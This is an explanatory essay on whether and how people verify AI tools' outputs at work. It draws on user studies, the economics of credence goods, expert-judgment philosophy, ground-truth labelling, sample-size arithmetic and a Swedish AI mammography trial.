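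Birdwatchers also have unusually good reasons to check. For many users, looking for the bird is the point of the hobby, whereas an accounts clerk doesn't get that pleasure from looking for an invoice. Kim and colleagues also interviewed only current users and relied on their descriptions of how they checked. People who had stopped using the app might have described their checking differently.

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* draws on both observing and questioning 15 participants, mostly doctoral students. They thought aloud for 60 to 90 minutes while they used AI tools to find papers, summarise them and develop research questions. Eight checked details such as names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes the same ones repeatedly. One read a paper's abstract first, to make sure the tool had not invented something or taken it out of context.

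A quick check would miss some of the errors participants described. One participant had caught ChatGPT citing a paper that didn't exist, but had also seen it cite a real paper with "no connection" to the subject. Someone who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the second error.

All 15 also used shortcuts, such as trusting a paper more if they knew its author's earlier work. This is a sensible way to choose what to read, but it only checks the paper, and the AI can still summarize a good paper badly.

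These participants probably checked more than most office workers would. Academics learn to verify citations, and many participants had learned to do research before AI tools were common. They also knew someone was watching and listening to their reasons. The study counts how many people used each kind of check, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's claims they verified.

Checking can raise or lower trust. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) interviewed four students at the University of Edinburgh. One had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Another trusted it more as he checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough", though he still wouldn't rely on it fully for important work.

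In the accompanying survey of 115 students, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at an average of 3.43 out of five, compared with 2.85 for the others. Some of the frequent users may have tested it as the second student did. Others may have got used to it without checking anything, or used it often because they already trusted it. Students who said they understood how such models work trusted it less than the rest (3.06 compared with 3.35).

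### What people do when someone is watching

Before 20 professionals used an AI agent to predict which employees would leave, Ma and colleagues asked them to rate how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, from 1 (the agent works on its own) to 5 (the person is fully involved). Two researchers later rated each recorded session on the same scale, so what participants said can be compared directly with what they did.

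Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. Of the eight experts, three had claimed more and five had claimed less. The senior designer who sent the agent only two messages had rated himself at 4, and the researchers rated him at 2. Only four of the 20 participants changed their rating after the exercise, and three of those raised it.

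The participants rated their usual work, so some novices may really be more involved when they know the subject. But one expert suggested that the opposite can also happen. He handed the whole task to several agents, ran out of time before he could review the result, and said he normally worked this way. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said.

The researchers also grouped the participants by how they reviewed the agent's work. In the table, completeness is how much of the required notebook they delivered, and validity is how sound the graders found its methods. The table excludes one participant who refused to go ahead with building a model.

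| How they reviewed the work | Participants | Of whom experts | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked it over superficially | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Examined it critically and gave corrections | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Nearly half of the participants checked the AI's work only superficially, even though a researcher was beside them. The four who examined it critically produced far less. Their methods scored somewhat better, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

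Even people who read everything on the screen may not be checking it. One designer said she couldn't "really pick out issues" but kept reading. After the main exercise, the participants reviewed another analysis without AI. About 70% of them noticed that it wrongly left out employees who had not adopted a particular tool, a mistake that was plain from the text. None noticed that it explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. To catch this, they would have had to compare the explanation with the number.

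### Why people skip the check

The most obvious reason users don't check is lack of time. Ma and colleagues gave participants half an hour to work on a notebook. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of it on average, while 11 who understood it less completed 76%. A manager who saw only the notebooks might well praise the participants who understood less. The advertising designers were under similar time pressure, and some stopped as soon as a draft passed the required score.

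Checking can require access to other information as well as time. The Kenyan and Nigerian users who complained of slow or unreliable connections were a little less likely to check AI output than the others (81% compared with 87%). Oyemike and colleagues think this may be because looking something up needs the same connection. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible. An office worker who has to request an old file from another department faces a similar obstacle.

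Often nobody asks users to check what an AI tool tells them. One of the data scientists in the attrition exercise said he and his colleagues now look at summaries in their daily work instead of the code and its output. Tools like CoSLR prompt users for approval, but not for what they looked at before giving it. Islam and colleagues suggest that the approval step could require more at the stages where an error would do the most damage, such as making the user open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it.

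Some people expect their firm to take the blame for an AI tool's mistakes, which can be reasonable if the firm bought the tool and a manager told everyone to use it. The HR company tried to prevent this by telling users that the risk was theirs. That gives them a motive to check, but no extra time or better access to the right answer. A sense of responsibility seems to influence some people. One product manager in the attrition exercise tried to research what she didn't know "so I can own my work output". But none of these studies tests whether people check more when they expect to be held responsible for the result.

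Others, like the senior designer, know too little about the task to check the result. To an observer, he would look much like the expert who chose not to verify the code. A reminder to check might help the expert, but the designer would need training or help from a colleague who knows the subject.

Users have better reason to skip checking when the stakes are low. Ten of the 15 researchers in the think-aloud study dealt with their doubts about AI by using it only for tasks where errors would matter little, such as getting a first overview of a subject. At the HR company, employees could use a summary to get a quick overview of a general question, and turn to documents or people when the question was specific or the risk was high.

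### When skipping the check is sensible

An employee who asks an AI tool for ten possible presentation titles doesn't need to verify anything, because reading the titles is enough to choose one. It also makes sense to skip the check when a mistake will be noticed before it does any harm. If a tool suggests a meeting room that is already taken, the booking system will reject the request and the employee will lose a minute.

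For more important work, the best use of limited time is usually to check only some answers. Suppose a clerk handles 100 outputs a day and has time to check ten. Ten of the 100 are difficult cases, such as handwritten receipts, and the tool gets 30% of those wrong, compared with 2% of the other 90. The tool therefore makes 4.8 errors a day on average, three of them in the difficult cases. If the clerk checks the ten difficult cases and recognises every error, they will find an average of three a day. Checking ten outputs at random would find about one every two days.

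The experienced birdwatchers did much the same when they doubted identifications of rare species and little brown birds. But a clerk who misjudges which cases are difficult will check the wrong ones, and may never discover the mistake.

An answer's purpose can also change after somebody decides not to check it. A rough estimate of a supplier's prices may be good enough for a conversation, but if a colleague later copies it into a budget, the decision not to check it no longer makes sense. The colleague may not know that anyone made that decision.

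### Passing the work to a colleague

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can shift effort from the person who uses it to whoever receives the work. It cites a survey of American desk workers in which 38% reported receiving "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but is poor. These workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Recipients can't always tell whether AI was involved, so some may have blamed AI for a colleague's own bad writing.

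Skipping a check can save the sender time but lose the firm more. Suppose a report takes five minutes to check and has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, which the recipient would need an hour to sort out. If the sender skips the check, the sender saves five minutes and the recipient loses six on average (10% of 60). If the report goes to ten people and each of them checks it, they will spend 50 minutes on a job the sender could have done in five. They may take even longer because, unlike the sender, they may not know what the report was meant to contain or where the figures came from.

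A worse possibility is that nobody checks the report, because the recipient assumes a careful colleague already has, while the sender expects the recipient to notice anything odd.

Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534 about the qualities they want in a co-worker, asking some about people and others about AI. Respondents wanted AI to make its work easy to inspect. One asked for a summary that would "clearly point out whether a statement is fact-based or inferred". In 59% of the comments about AI on qualities such as ownership of the outcome, respondents wrote that accountability had to stay with people.

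Choudhuri and colleagues also cite research in which workers said that as their confidence in AI grew, their critical thinking shifted towards verifying its output and fitting it into their work. If they are right, someone who forwards an AI report without checking it skips much of the thinking left to them.

Senders could help by saying what they haven't checked, but this can damage their reputation. According to research that Choudhuri and colleagues cite, people who disclose that they used AI may lose some of their colleagues' trust and seem less competent, which gives senders a reason to hide what recipients need to know. Even if senders admit that they used AI, this doesn't tell the recipient whether they went through the report line by line or never opened it. It would be more useful to write that the figures match the March accounts but nobody has checked the section on contracts,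 so that the recipient knows where to start.

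## What it takes to find out whether a decision was correct

A colleague can confirm that a report's figures match the March accounts because somebody kept those accounts without the AI tool's help. Many other decisions leave nothing of the kind to look up. Finding out how often a tool is right takes six things:

- a standard of correctness
- a way for the user to reach the right answer without the tool
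- evidence of both kinds of error, so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both come to light
- an answer that arrives in time
- enough cases to tell a good tool from a lucky one
- permission to act on the findings

A worker who has a standard for correctness and an independent answer can determine whether one decision was correct. Judging the tool requires a record of many decisions, including the errors on both sides. Workers can do little with what they learn unless they also have permission to act on it.

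### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

Without a standard for what counts as correct, disagreeing with a tool does not show whether the tool is wrong. Two managers might argue over whether a chatbot's slogan is better than an agency's, and neither could show that the other was mistaken. The firm could set a standard by deciding that the better slogan is the one more people remember a week later. It could then test the chatbot's slogans, but only for memorability, so a slogan that people remembered because it annoyed them would still pass.

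Sometimes a right answer exists but the user can't tell what it is. A manager who reads no Polish might ask a chatbot to translate a supplier's contract. Any Polish speaker could read whether the contract allows 30 days for payment or 60, but the manager can only ask the chatbot again, which isn't an independent check.

The clerk who examined only flagged expense claims had the receipts but never saw the wrong claims that the tool let through. One-sided evidence can also make a tool worse. People notice junk mail that gets past an email filter, but they seldom look in the junk folder, which may contain a customer's order. If users complain only about the errors they see, the supplier will make the filter stricter, and it will lose more orders.

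A user can discover a wrong decision too late to correct it but early enough to learn about the tool. A clerk who spots a wrong payment within the hour may be able to stop it. After a month, the firm has to ask for its money back, but the clerk can still learn that the tool misreads that supplier's invoices. A badly drafted contract, however, may cause no trouble for five years. By then the firm will probably have replaced the tool that drafted it, and the failure will be poor evidence about the new one.

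A firm that asks an AI tool where to build its only warehouse has one outcome to judge the advice by. If the warehouse does well, the advice may have been good, or business may have improved everywhere.

The bank staff Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed had to explain loan decisions they had no authority to change. If one of them found that the system had misread an applicant's income, the applicant would still not get the loan. Staff who can't correct errors also have little reason to keep looking for them. It would help if they could at least report errors to someone who can correct the system.

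### At sight, with effort, later or never

Decisions differ in when the right answer becomes available and in what it costs to get.

| When the user can check | Example | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| At sight | A sum | Adding the figures again |
| With effort | A citation | Finding the source and reading it |
| Only later | A sales forecast | Waiting, then counting the sales |
| Never | A rejected job applicant | Seeing how the applicant would have done, which nobody can |

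If a tool adds train fares of £12, £15 and £20 and gets £57, anyone who looks at the figures can see the mistake. That check covers only the addition, not whether the employee took those trains.

A user checking a citation can find out in a minute whether the source exists, but may need an hour, and some knowledge of the subject, to decide whether it supports the claim. This difference makes it tempting to check only that the source exists.

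Acting on a sales forecast can hide its errors, and a shop discovers forecasts that are too high much more easily than forecasts that are too low. Say a tool predicts that a shop will sell 1,000 umbrellas in May. The shop orders 1,000 and sells them all, so the forecast looks perfect. But if another 400 customers wanted one and found the shelf empty, the right figure was 1,400. If the tool had predicted 1,500 and the shop had ordered that many, 100 unsold umbrellas would have shown that the forecast was too high.

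A firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, which is called the selective labels problem. It could eventually find out whether the tool ranks applicants well by hiring a few low-ranked ones at random and comparing their work with that of its other hires. If the tool works, some of these people will do badly, and the firm has to decide whether the knowledge is worth hiring them. A hospital could not run a similar test by randomly withholding treatment from patients who plainly need it.

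The same decision can belong in different rows for different people. A bilingual colleague, for example, can check the Polish contract at sight. Users can also misjudge which row a decision belongs in. For example, a clear summary seems checkable at sight because it makes sense, but only someone who reads the original can tell what it left out.

### Goods that buyers can't judge even afterwards

Economists met this problem in markets for repairs and medical treatment. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, describes an earlier classification with three types of good. Buyers already know what they need to know about ordinary goods, such as petrol. They have to inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, after buying or using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and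 Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not know even after using them.

A customer can see how things turned out but not what had been needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives examples of this. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had nothing wrong with them, and a patient may feel fine after losing a healthy appendix. A bad result can mislead people too, because a wisdom tooth that hurts today may have been in perfect condition at the last check-up.

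A shortlist from a hiring tool is partly an experience good and partly a credence good, because the firm will learn whether the people it hired can do the job, but not whether the tool rejected better candidates.

Something is often a credence good because the buyer lacks expertise or information that someone else has. A second mechanic could look at the old brake shoes and say whether they had years left. Similarly, an employee who asks an HR chatbot about parental leave and takes the 12 weeks it mentions may never discover that the policy allowed 16, although someone in the HR department could have told them in a minute.

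Economists have mostly studied how sellers exploit this ignorance. A mechanic who earns more from replacing brakes than from inspecting them has a reason to say the brakes are faulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry about this after they have paid. Users of an AI tool may worry less, because the tool isn't trying to cheat them, but an honest mistake about parental leave is as hard to spot as a lie. If customers can't tell an accurate hiring tool from an inaccurate one, a supplier that spends a year improving accuracy will also struggle to charge more for it, and may do better to work on a smoother interface instead.

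### How a novice can judge an expert

People who can't check an answer can still look for evidence about whoever gave it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The question is an old one: in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman considers five sources of evidence:

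- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A worker has some access to all five for an AI tool, but most are weaker than they look.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, so Goldman suggests comparing how well disagreeing experts answer objections. An expert who answers every objection while the rival answers none probably knows more. Goldman is warier of judging experts by quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. Chatbots readily give arguments, and their replies are almost always quick and smooth whether or not they are right, so smoothness is very little help to a user judging an answer.

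An employee might put the same question to a second tool to see whether it agrees with the first. Goldman shows that the number of people who agree can be worthless as evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. A second source's agreement is evidence only if that source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong.

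A second tool's agreement can add a lot of evidence or none, depending on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. If an employee has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and asks a tool that is right 90% of the time, its answer is 90% likely to be right. If a second tool is equally accurate, makes its mistakes independently and gives the same answer, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If both tools run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90%. The employee would see two matching answers in either case, and may not know which model either tool uses.

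Appraisals of AI tools include published test scores, audits and an employer's approval. A graduate's exam result is a fair guide to what that person can do in an office, because people who pass such exams usually have related abilities. It is less clear what a model can do there if it passes the same exam.

Although a tool has no interests, the company that sells it does. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a reason to ask who measured a tool's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since the companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. An employee can often find out who measured a tool's accuracy without understanding the measurement.

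Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about an expert. But someone who can't judge an expert's answers doesn't seem able to count how many were right. Goldman's solution is that a novice may be able to check a statement at one time but not at another. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it will happen, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to mend an air conditioner can feel whether it is blowing cold air.

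Goldman adds that such successes are unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. An accounts clerk should therefore be more impressed by a tool that correctly identifies the one duplicate among 500 invoices than by one that correctly answers a yes-or-no question about a single invoice, which random guessing would get right half the time.

Novices can confirm only some experts' reliability in this way, but those experts can vouch for others and train them. An employee who knows from experience that a payroll specialist is reliable can reasonably accept the specialist's opinion of a payroll tool. Goldman thinks it plausible that people trained by proven experts will have comparable knowledge. The reliability of one version of an AI tool is weaker evidence that the next will be reliable, since a supplier can change a great deal between versions.

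*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic and doubts that novices who try to assess rival experts reliably end up with better justified judgments. This is a serious worry about someone listening to a debate between scientists, but it has less force for an office tool that a firm can test on hundreds of old cases, because the novice only has to count how often it was right. Goldman himself concludes that novices can sometimes establish an expert's track record, but that a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses.

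### When the right answers are in doubt

People need reliable answers to compare a tool's decisions with before they can count its mistakes. In machine learning, "ground truth" often means the answers that developers attach to the cases they use to train and test a model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring model that learns from past candidates, each labeled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Somebody had to decide which candidates were good, and the model's accuracy score depends on that decision.

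In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe a large American hospital that took such scores seriously. For 11 months in 2019, they observed 23 managers in its radiology department, most of them practising radiologists, as they assessed five AI tools. One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand, another outlined brain tumours, two looked for breast cancer, and the last sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five had impressive published results. The skeletal-age tool scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' answers.

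The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, with their senior colleagues supplying the right answers, and all five tools disappointed them. The brain-tumour tool had included half the scalp in its outlines, which one manager called "atrocious".

When the managers looked for reasons, they began to doubt the answers used to judge the tools, as well as the tools themselves. Radiologists use different reference books to judge skeletal age, and the same radiologist may judge one X-ray differently on different days. The managers couldn't agree on how to outline a brain tumour, and they found faults in a colleague's outline too. One manager explained that the standard was the radiologist's reading, "but is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

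When a tool and the experts disagree, a score for agreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the experts mislabel 10% of cases, a perfect tool will score 90%, and a tool that has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes will score 100%. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases.

For breast cancer, better standards exist. Doctors can do a biopsy, examining tissue under a microscope, or wait to see whether cancer appears. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. The hospital's trials mostly relied on one radiologist's opinion. The developers of the tool that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) had used biopsy results, so the tool's worse results at the hospital may partly reflect the weaker standard used there.

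In the published comparisons, radiologists working for the tool's developers judged each mammogram without looking at the patient's earlier ones. This was fair to the software, but ignoring earlier mammograms in practice would be malpractice. A tool that outperforms doctors under those conditions might not outperform them in their normal work.

The hospital continued with three of the five tools even though it was unsure how accurate they were, but it had some idea of the consequences of their errors. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists looked at X-rays, and they would still look at all of them. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. The breast-cancer tools offered no such clear advantage, and their future remained uncertain.

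Poor labels also make good and bad tools harder to tell apart. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the right answers are very uncertain, a test may show no difference between an expert and someone who labels cases at random. A user who is often wrong has the same problem if they judge a tool by how often it agrees with them.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that the labels used to check a model's answers all depend on human choices. Researchers who trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain found it 74% accurate. When they merged the types into five, a newly trained model was 92% accurate. That is an improvement only if the people choosing a landing site don't need the finer distinctions. An office tool that sorts customers' emails could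 likewise become more accurate by using fewer folders.

Högberg and colleagues also discuss a well-known mushroom dataset with only two labels, "edible" and "poisonous". Its makers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is sensible advice for someone picking mushrooms, but a model that correctly recognised a harmless one could be marked wrong. Högberg and colleagues are right that people chose the labels. Their title overstates this, because whether a mushroom will poison somebody doesn't depend on how anyone labels it, and so a label can be wrong.

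### How many checks are enough

Even with perfect answers to compare against, a few checks prove little. The arithmetic starts from the chance that a faulty tool passes. If a tool gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, one decision picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians often ask which rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

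(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, a user who finds no errors in *n* random checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Checks without an error | Highest error rate by the rule of three | Exact figure |
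|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A clerk who has checked three decisions and found them all correct still can't rule out a high error rate. Even after 30 checks without an error, the rate could be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such checks, which would cost £300 at £1 each.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wanted surgeons to learn this rule, which they took from a 1983 paper. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 in the largest series and 120 in 1,000 in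 the smallest. They stress that these figures are worst cases, not estimates. The figure is higher when fewer operations have been reported, even if the operation is no more dangerous.

The rule assumes that the user picks cases at random and recognises every error. A clerk who would notice only half of the errors needs 600 clean checks, not 300, to lower the limit to 1%. If the supplier replaces the model, the clerk has to start counting again.

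The expense tool described earlier let through 960 claims, of which 20 were wrong. If a clerk picks 100 of them at random, the chance that the first is right is 940 in 960. If it is right, the chance that the second is also right is 939 in 959, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives the chance that every claim picked is right, which is about 0.11, so the clerk has about an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong claim.

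| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one wrong claim | Wrong claims found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 89% | 2.1 |
| 200 | 99% | 4.2 |

Checking about a tenth of the claims is therefore usually enough to show that the tool misses some. A clerk who is unlucky and finds none still can't rule out errors, because by the rule of three up to 3% of the claims, or about 29, could be wrong.

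Measuring how many the tool misses is harder. A clerk who finds two wrong claims in a sample of 100 would estimate an error rate of 2%, but the true number of wrong claims among the 960 could reasonably be anything from three to more than 60. At the costs assumed earlier, checking every claim saves money only if more than 2% are wrong, so the clerk couldn't tell from this sample whether a full check would be worthwhile.

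### Two years of waiting for the answer

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is an example of thorough checking when errors are rare and slow to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI support, not software with people.

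If screening finds a suspicious area, further tests show fairly soon whether the woman has cancer. A missed cancer doesn't lead to further tests, because the woman goes home with a normal result. The researchers therefore counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published a safety check part-way through, but left the interval cancer count, their main question, until two years of follow-up were complete. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, at the time of the safety check they had results for 80,033 women and knew that screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, but they didn't yet know how many it had missed.

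| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening with AI support found a larger share of the cancers without giving more healthy women false alarms.

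The evidence about misses is less certain. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better. Even this conclusion required more than 50,000 women in each group, because interval cancers are so rare.

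The percentages also imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, a difference of roughly 80, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women a great deal, but a two-year follow-up can't show how those cancers would have developed if they had not been found.

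Not every interval cancer means that someone misread a mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that about 30% of cancers in women who attend screening are interval cancers. Some of these grew after the mammogram or could not have shown up on it. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) went back to the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two experienced radiologists sorted the mammograms into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers had missed the cancer, so this method again relies on expert opinion. The trial did not need this sorting because it assigned women at random, so cancers that nobody could have seen should have been about equally common in both groups.

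### What one user could not have found out

A radiologist who took part in the trial could not have learned its result from their own work. If a radiologist read 5,000 mammograms a year, then at the trial's rates about eight of those women would go on to have an interval cancer with AI support, and about nine without it. Nobody could tell a difference of one case a year from chance, and the radiologist might not hear about the cases if other doctors diagnosed them. The women had even less information, because the examination is the same for them either way, as Lund University points out.

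The researchers could find out more because they controlled who got which kind of screening, followed everyone for two years and added up the results. Charities and public bodies paid for the trial, so by Goldman's test of interests it is better evidence than a supplier's own figures.

An ordinary firm can do some of this with few resources. A clerk who has time for ten random checks a month would need two and a half years to complete 300, but 30 clerks who pool their checks can do it in a month. The firm can have someone read a sample of invoices without seeing the tool's answers, so they don't influence the reader. It can include cases that the tool didn't flag, which no clerk would otherwise open. It can also demand a correction from the supplier or stop using the tool.

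Firms still need these local checks when a tool has been through a trial elsewhere. The Swedish result applies to one way of combining software with radiologists, and the American hospital found that tools with excellent published scores did badly on its own cases. Employees benefit from their firm's checks only if the firm tells them what it found. A clerk who hears that the invoice tool "passed testing" doesn't know when to doubt it. The clerk would learn much more from hearing that colleagues checked 300 random invoices in March and found two errors, both on handwritten receipts.

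## Whether explanations, sources and confidence scores help users spot errors

A clerk who has heard that the invoice tool misreads some handwritten receipts still has to decide whether it has misread this one. To help with such decisions, many tools show a reason, a confidence score or a link to a source alongside the answer. Whether these additions help depends on how users interpret them. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and describe how people get from one to the other in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model.

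### How users judge a tool from cues

The model starts from the fact that nobody can observe directly how trustworthy a system is. People judge it from cues, much as they might decide that a talkative stranger in colourful clothes is an extravert. A cue can be anything that seems to reveal something about the system, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a crash, the time it takes to answer or the maker's logo. Schlicker and colleagues borrow four conditions for an accurate judgment from research on how people assess each other's personalities:

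1. The cue is relevant, meaning that it goes with how trustworthy the system really is. Performance on the task is relevant. The popularity of the brand is less so.
2. The cue is available. The quality of the training data may matter a great deal, but users often have no access to it.
3. The user detects it. Someone in a hurry may miss a faint link to the tool's known limitations.
4. The user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

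If any of these fails, the cue doesn't help. Suppose a supplier publishes the tool's error rate for handwritten receipts. If 30 of 100 clerks open the page and 10 of those realise that it applies to their work, the cue has improved the judgment of only 10 people, although it was relevant and available to all 100.

Even people who find the right information have difficulty deciding how much weight to give it. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced laypeople more than the results of large-scale tests did. In other research, errors at the start of someone's experience with a system had more influence than later ones.

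One person's judgment of a system becomes a cue for the next person, which saves people a lot of work. For example, a developer tests a system and reports its accuracy. A certification body reads the report, runs its own tests and issues a label. A manager sees the label and recommends the system, and an employee notices that colleagues seem happy with it. Schlicker and colleagues call these "secondary cues", because they come from someone's assessment rather than from the system itself.

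People who pass on a judgment about an AI system have applied their own standards and may leave things out. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, the certification body may not learn how many of the important cases the system misses. A manager may say the system "works well" because it cuts costs, and an employee may take this to mean that its answers are correct. Some of the information passed on is deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Information can also travel in the other direction, for instance when an employee's bug report leads the developers to think less of their system and improve it.

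### Two cues that look the same on every answer

The model helps explain why a machine's apparent objectivity misleads people. A score out of 100 is available on every output and easy to notice, and people who believe machines are impartial give it a lot of weight. But the score has little relevance to whether the output is right, because a supplier can put a neat score on the output of a bad formula as easily as on that of a good one.

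Fluent writing used to be a better sign of knowledge, because a person who can write clearly about tax rules has usually learned something about tax. Chatbots write just as fluently when they are wrong, but readers may still trust fluent writing as much as they used to. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, cite a review's warning about a "fluency trap", in which conversational AI makes people feel they understand more and trust it more without reliably improving their decisions.

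Both cues also look the same on right and wrong answers, which makes it hard to use them to spot errors. A certificate has the same problem. It may be good evidence about the tool as a whole, but it applies equally to the invoice the tool has misread. To spot that error, the clerk needs something that tends to change when an answer is wrong.

Suppose a tool gives a clerk 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and puts a warning on half of the wrong answers and one in 20 of the right ones. The clerk sees 95 warnings, and 50 of them (53%) are on wrong answers. Among the 905 answers without a warning, only 50 (5.5%) are wrong. The warnings are imperfect, but they help the clerk decide which answers to check. If all 1,000 answers are equally well written, the clerk can't use the quality of the writing to do this.

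### Explanations that made wrong scores more convincing

Research from around 2020 gave mixed evidence on whether explaining a particular output helps people spot errors. An explanation could help because a wrong output should come with a reason that looks wrong. According to Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, explanations helped people recognise inaccurate outputs in some experiments, but in others, including one by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, they made people more likely to accept those outputs.

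To find out why, Hunsicker and colleagues ran an online experiment in August and September 2022. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was, from 0% to 100%. Three of the estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the estimate. When the estimate was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, the grade had a strong negative effect and English skills had a negative effect, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers hoped that participants would compare the chart with the CV and realise that something had gone wrong.

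People noticed the bad estimates to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points on average when it was wrong and 15 when it was accurate. After each estimate, they reported how closely it matched what they had expected, and the wrong ones surprised them more. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this surprise accounted for all of accuracy's effect on trust and about 40% of its effect on how far people's ratings differed from the algorithm's.

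People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of five, compared with 2.58 without a chart). They also stayed closer to its wrong estimates and were no more surprised by them. The charts made no clear difference when the estimate was accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may convince people, whatever it contains.

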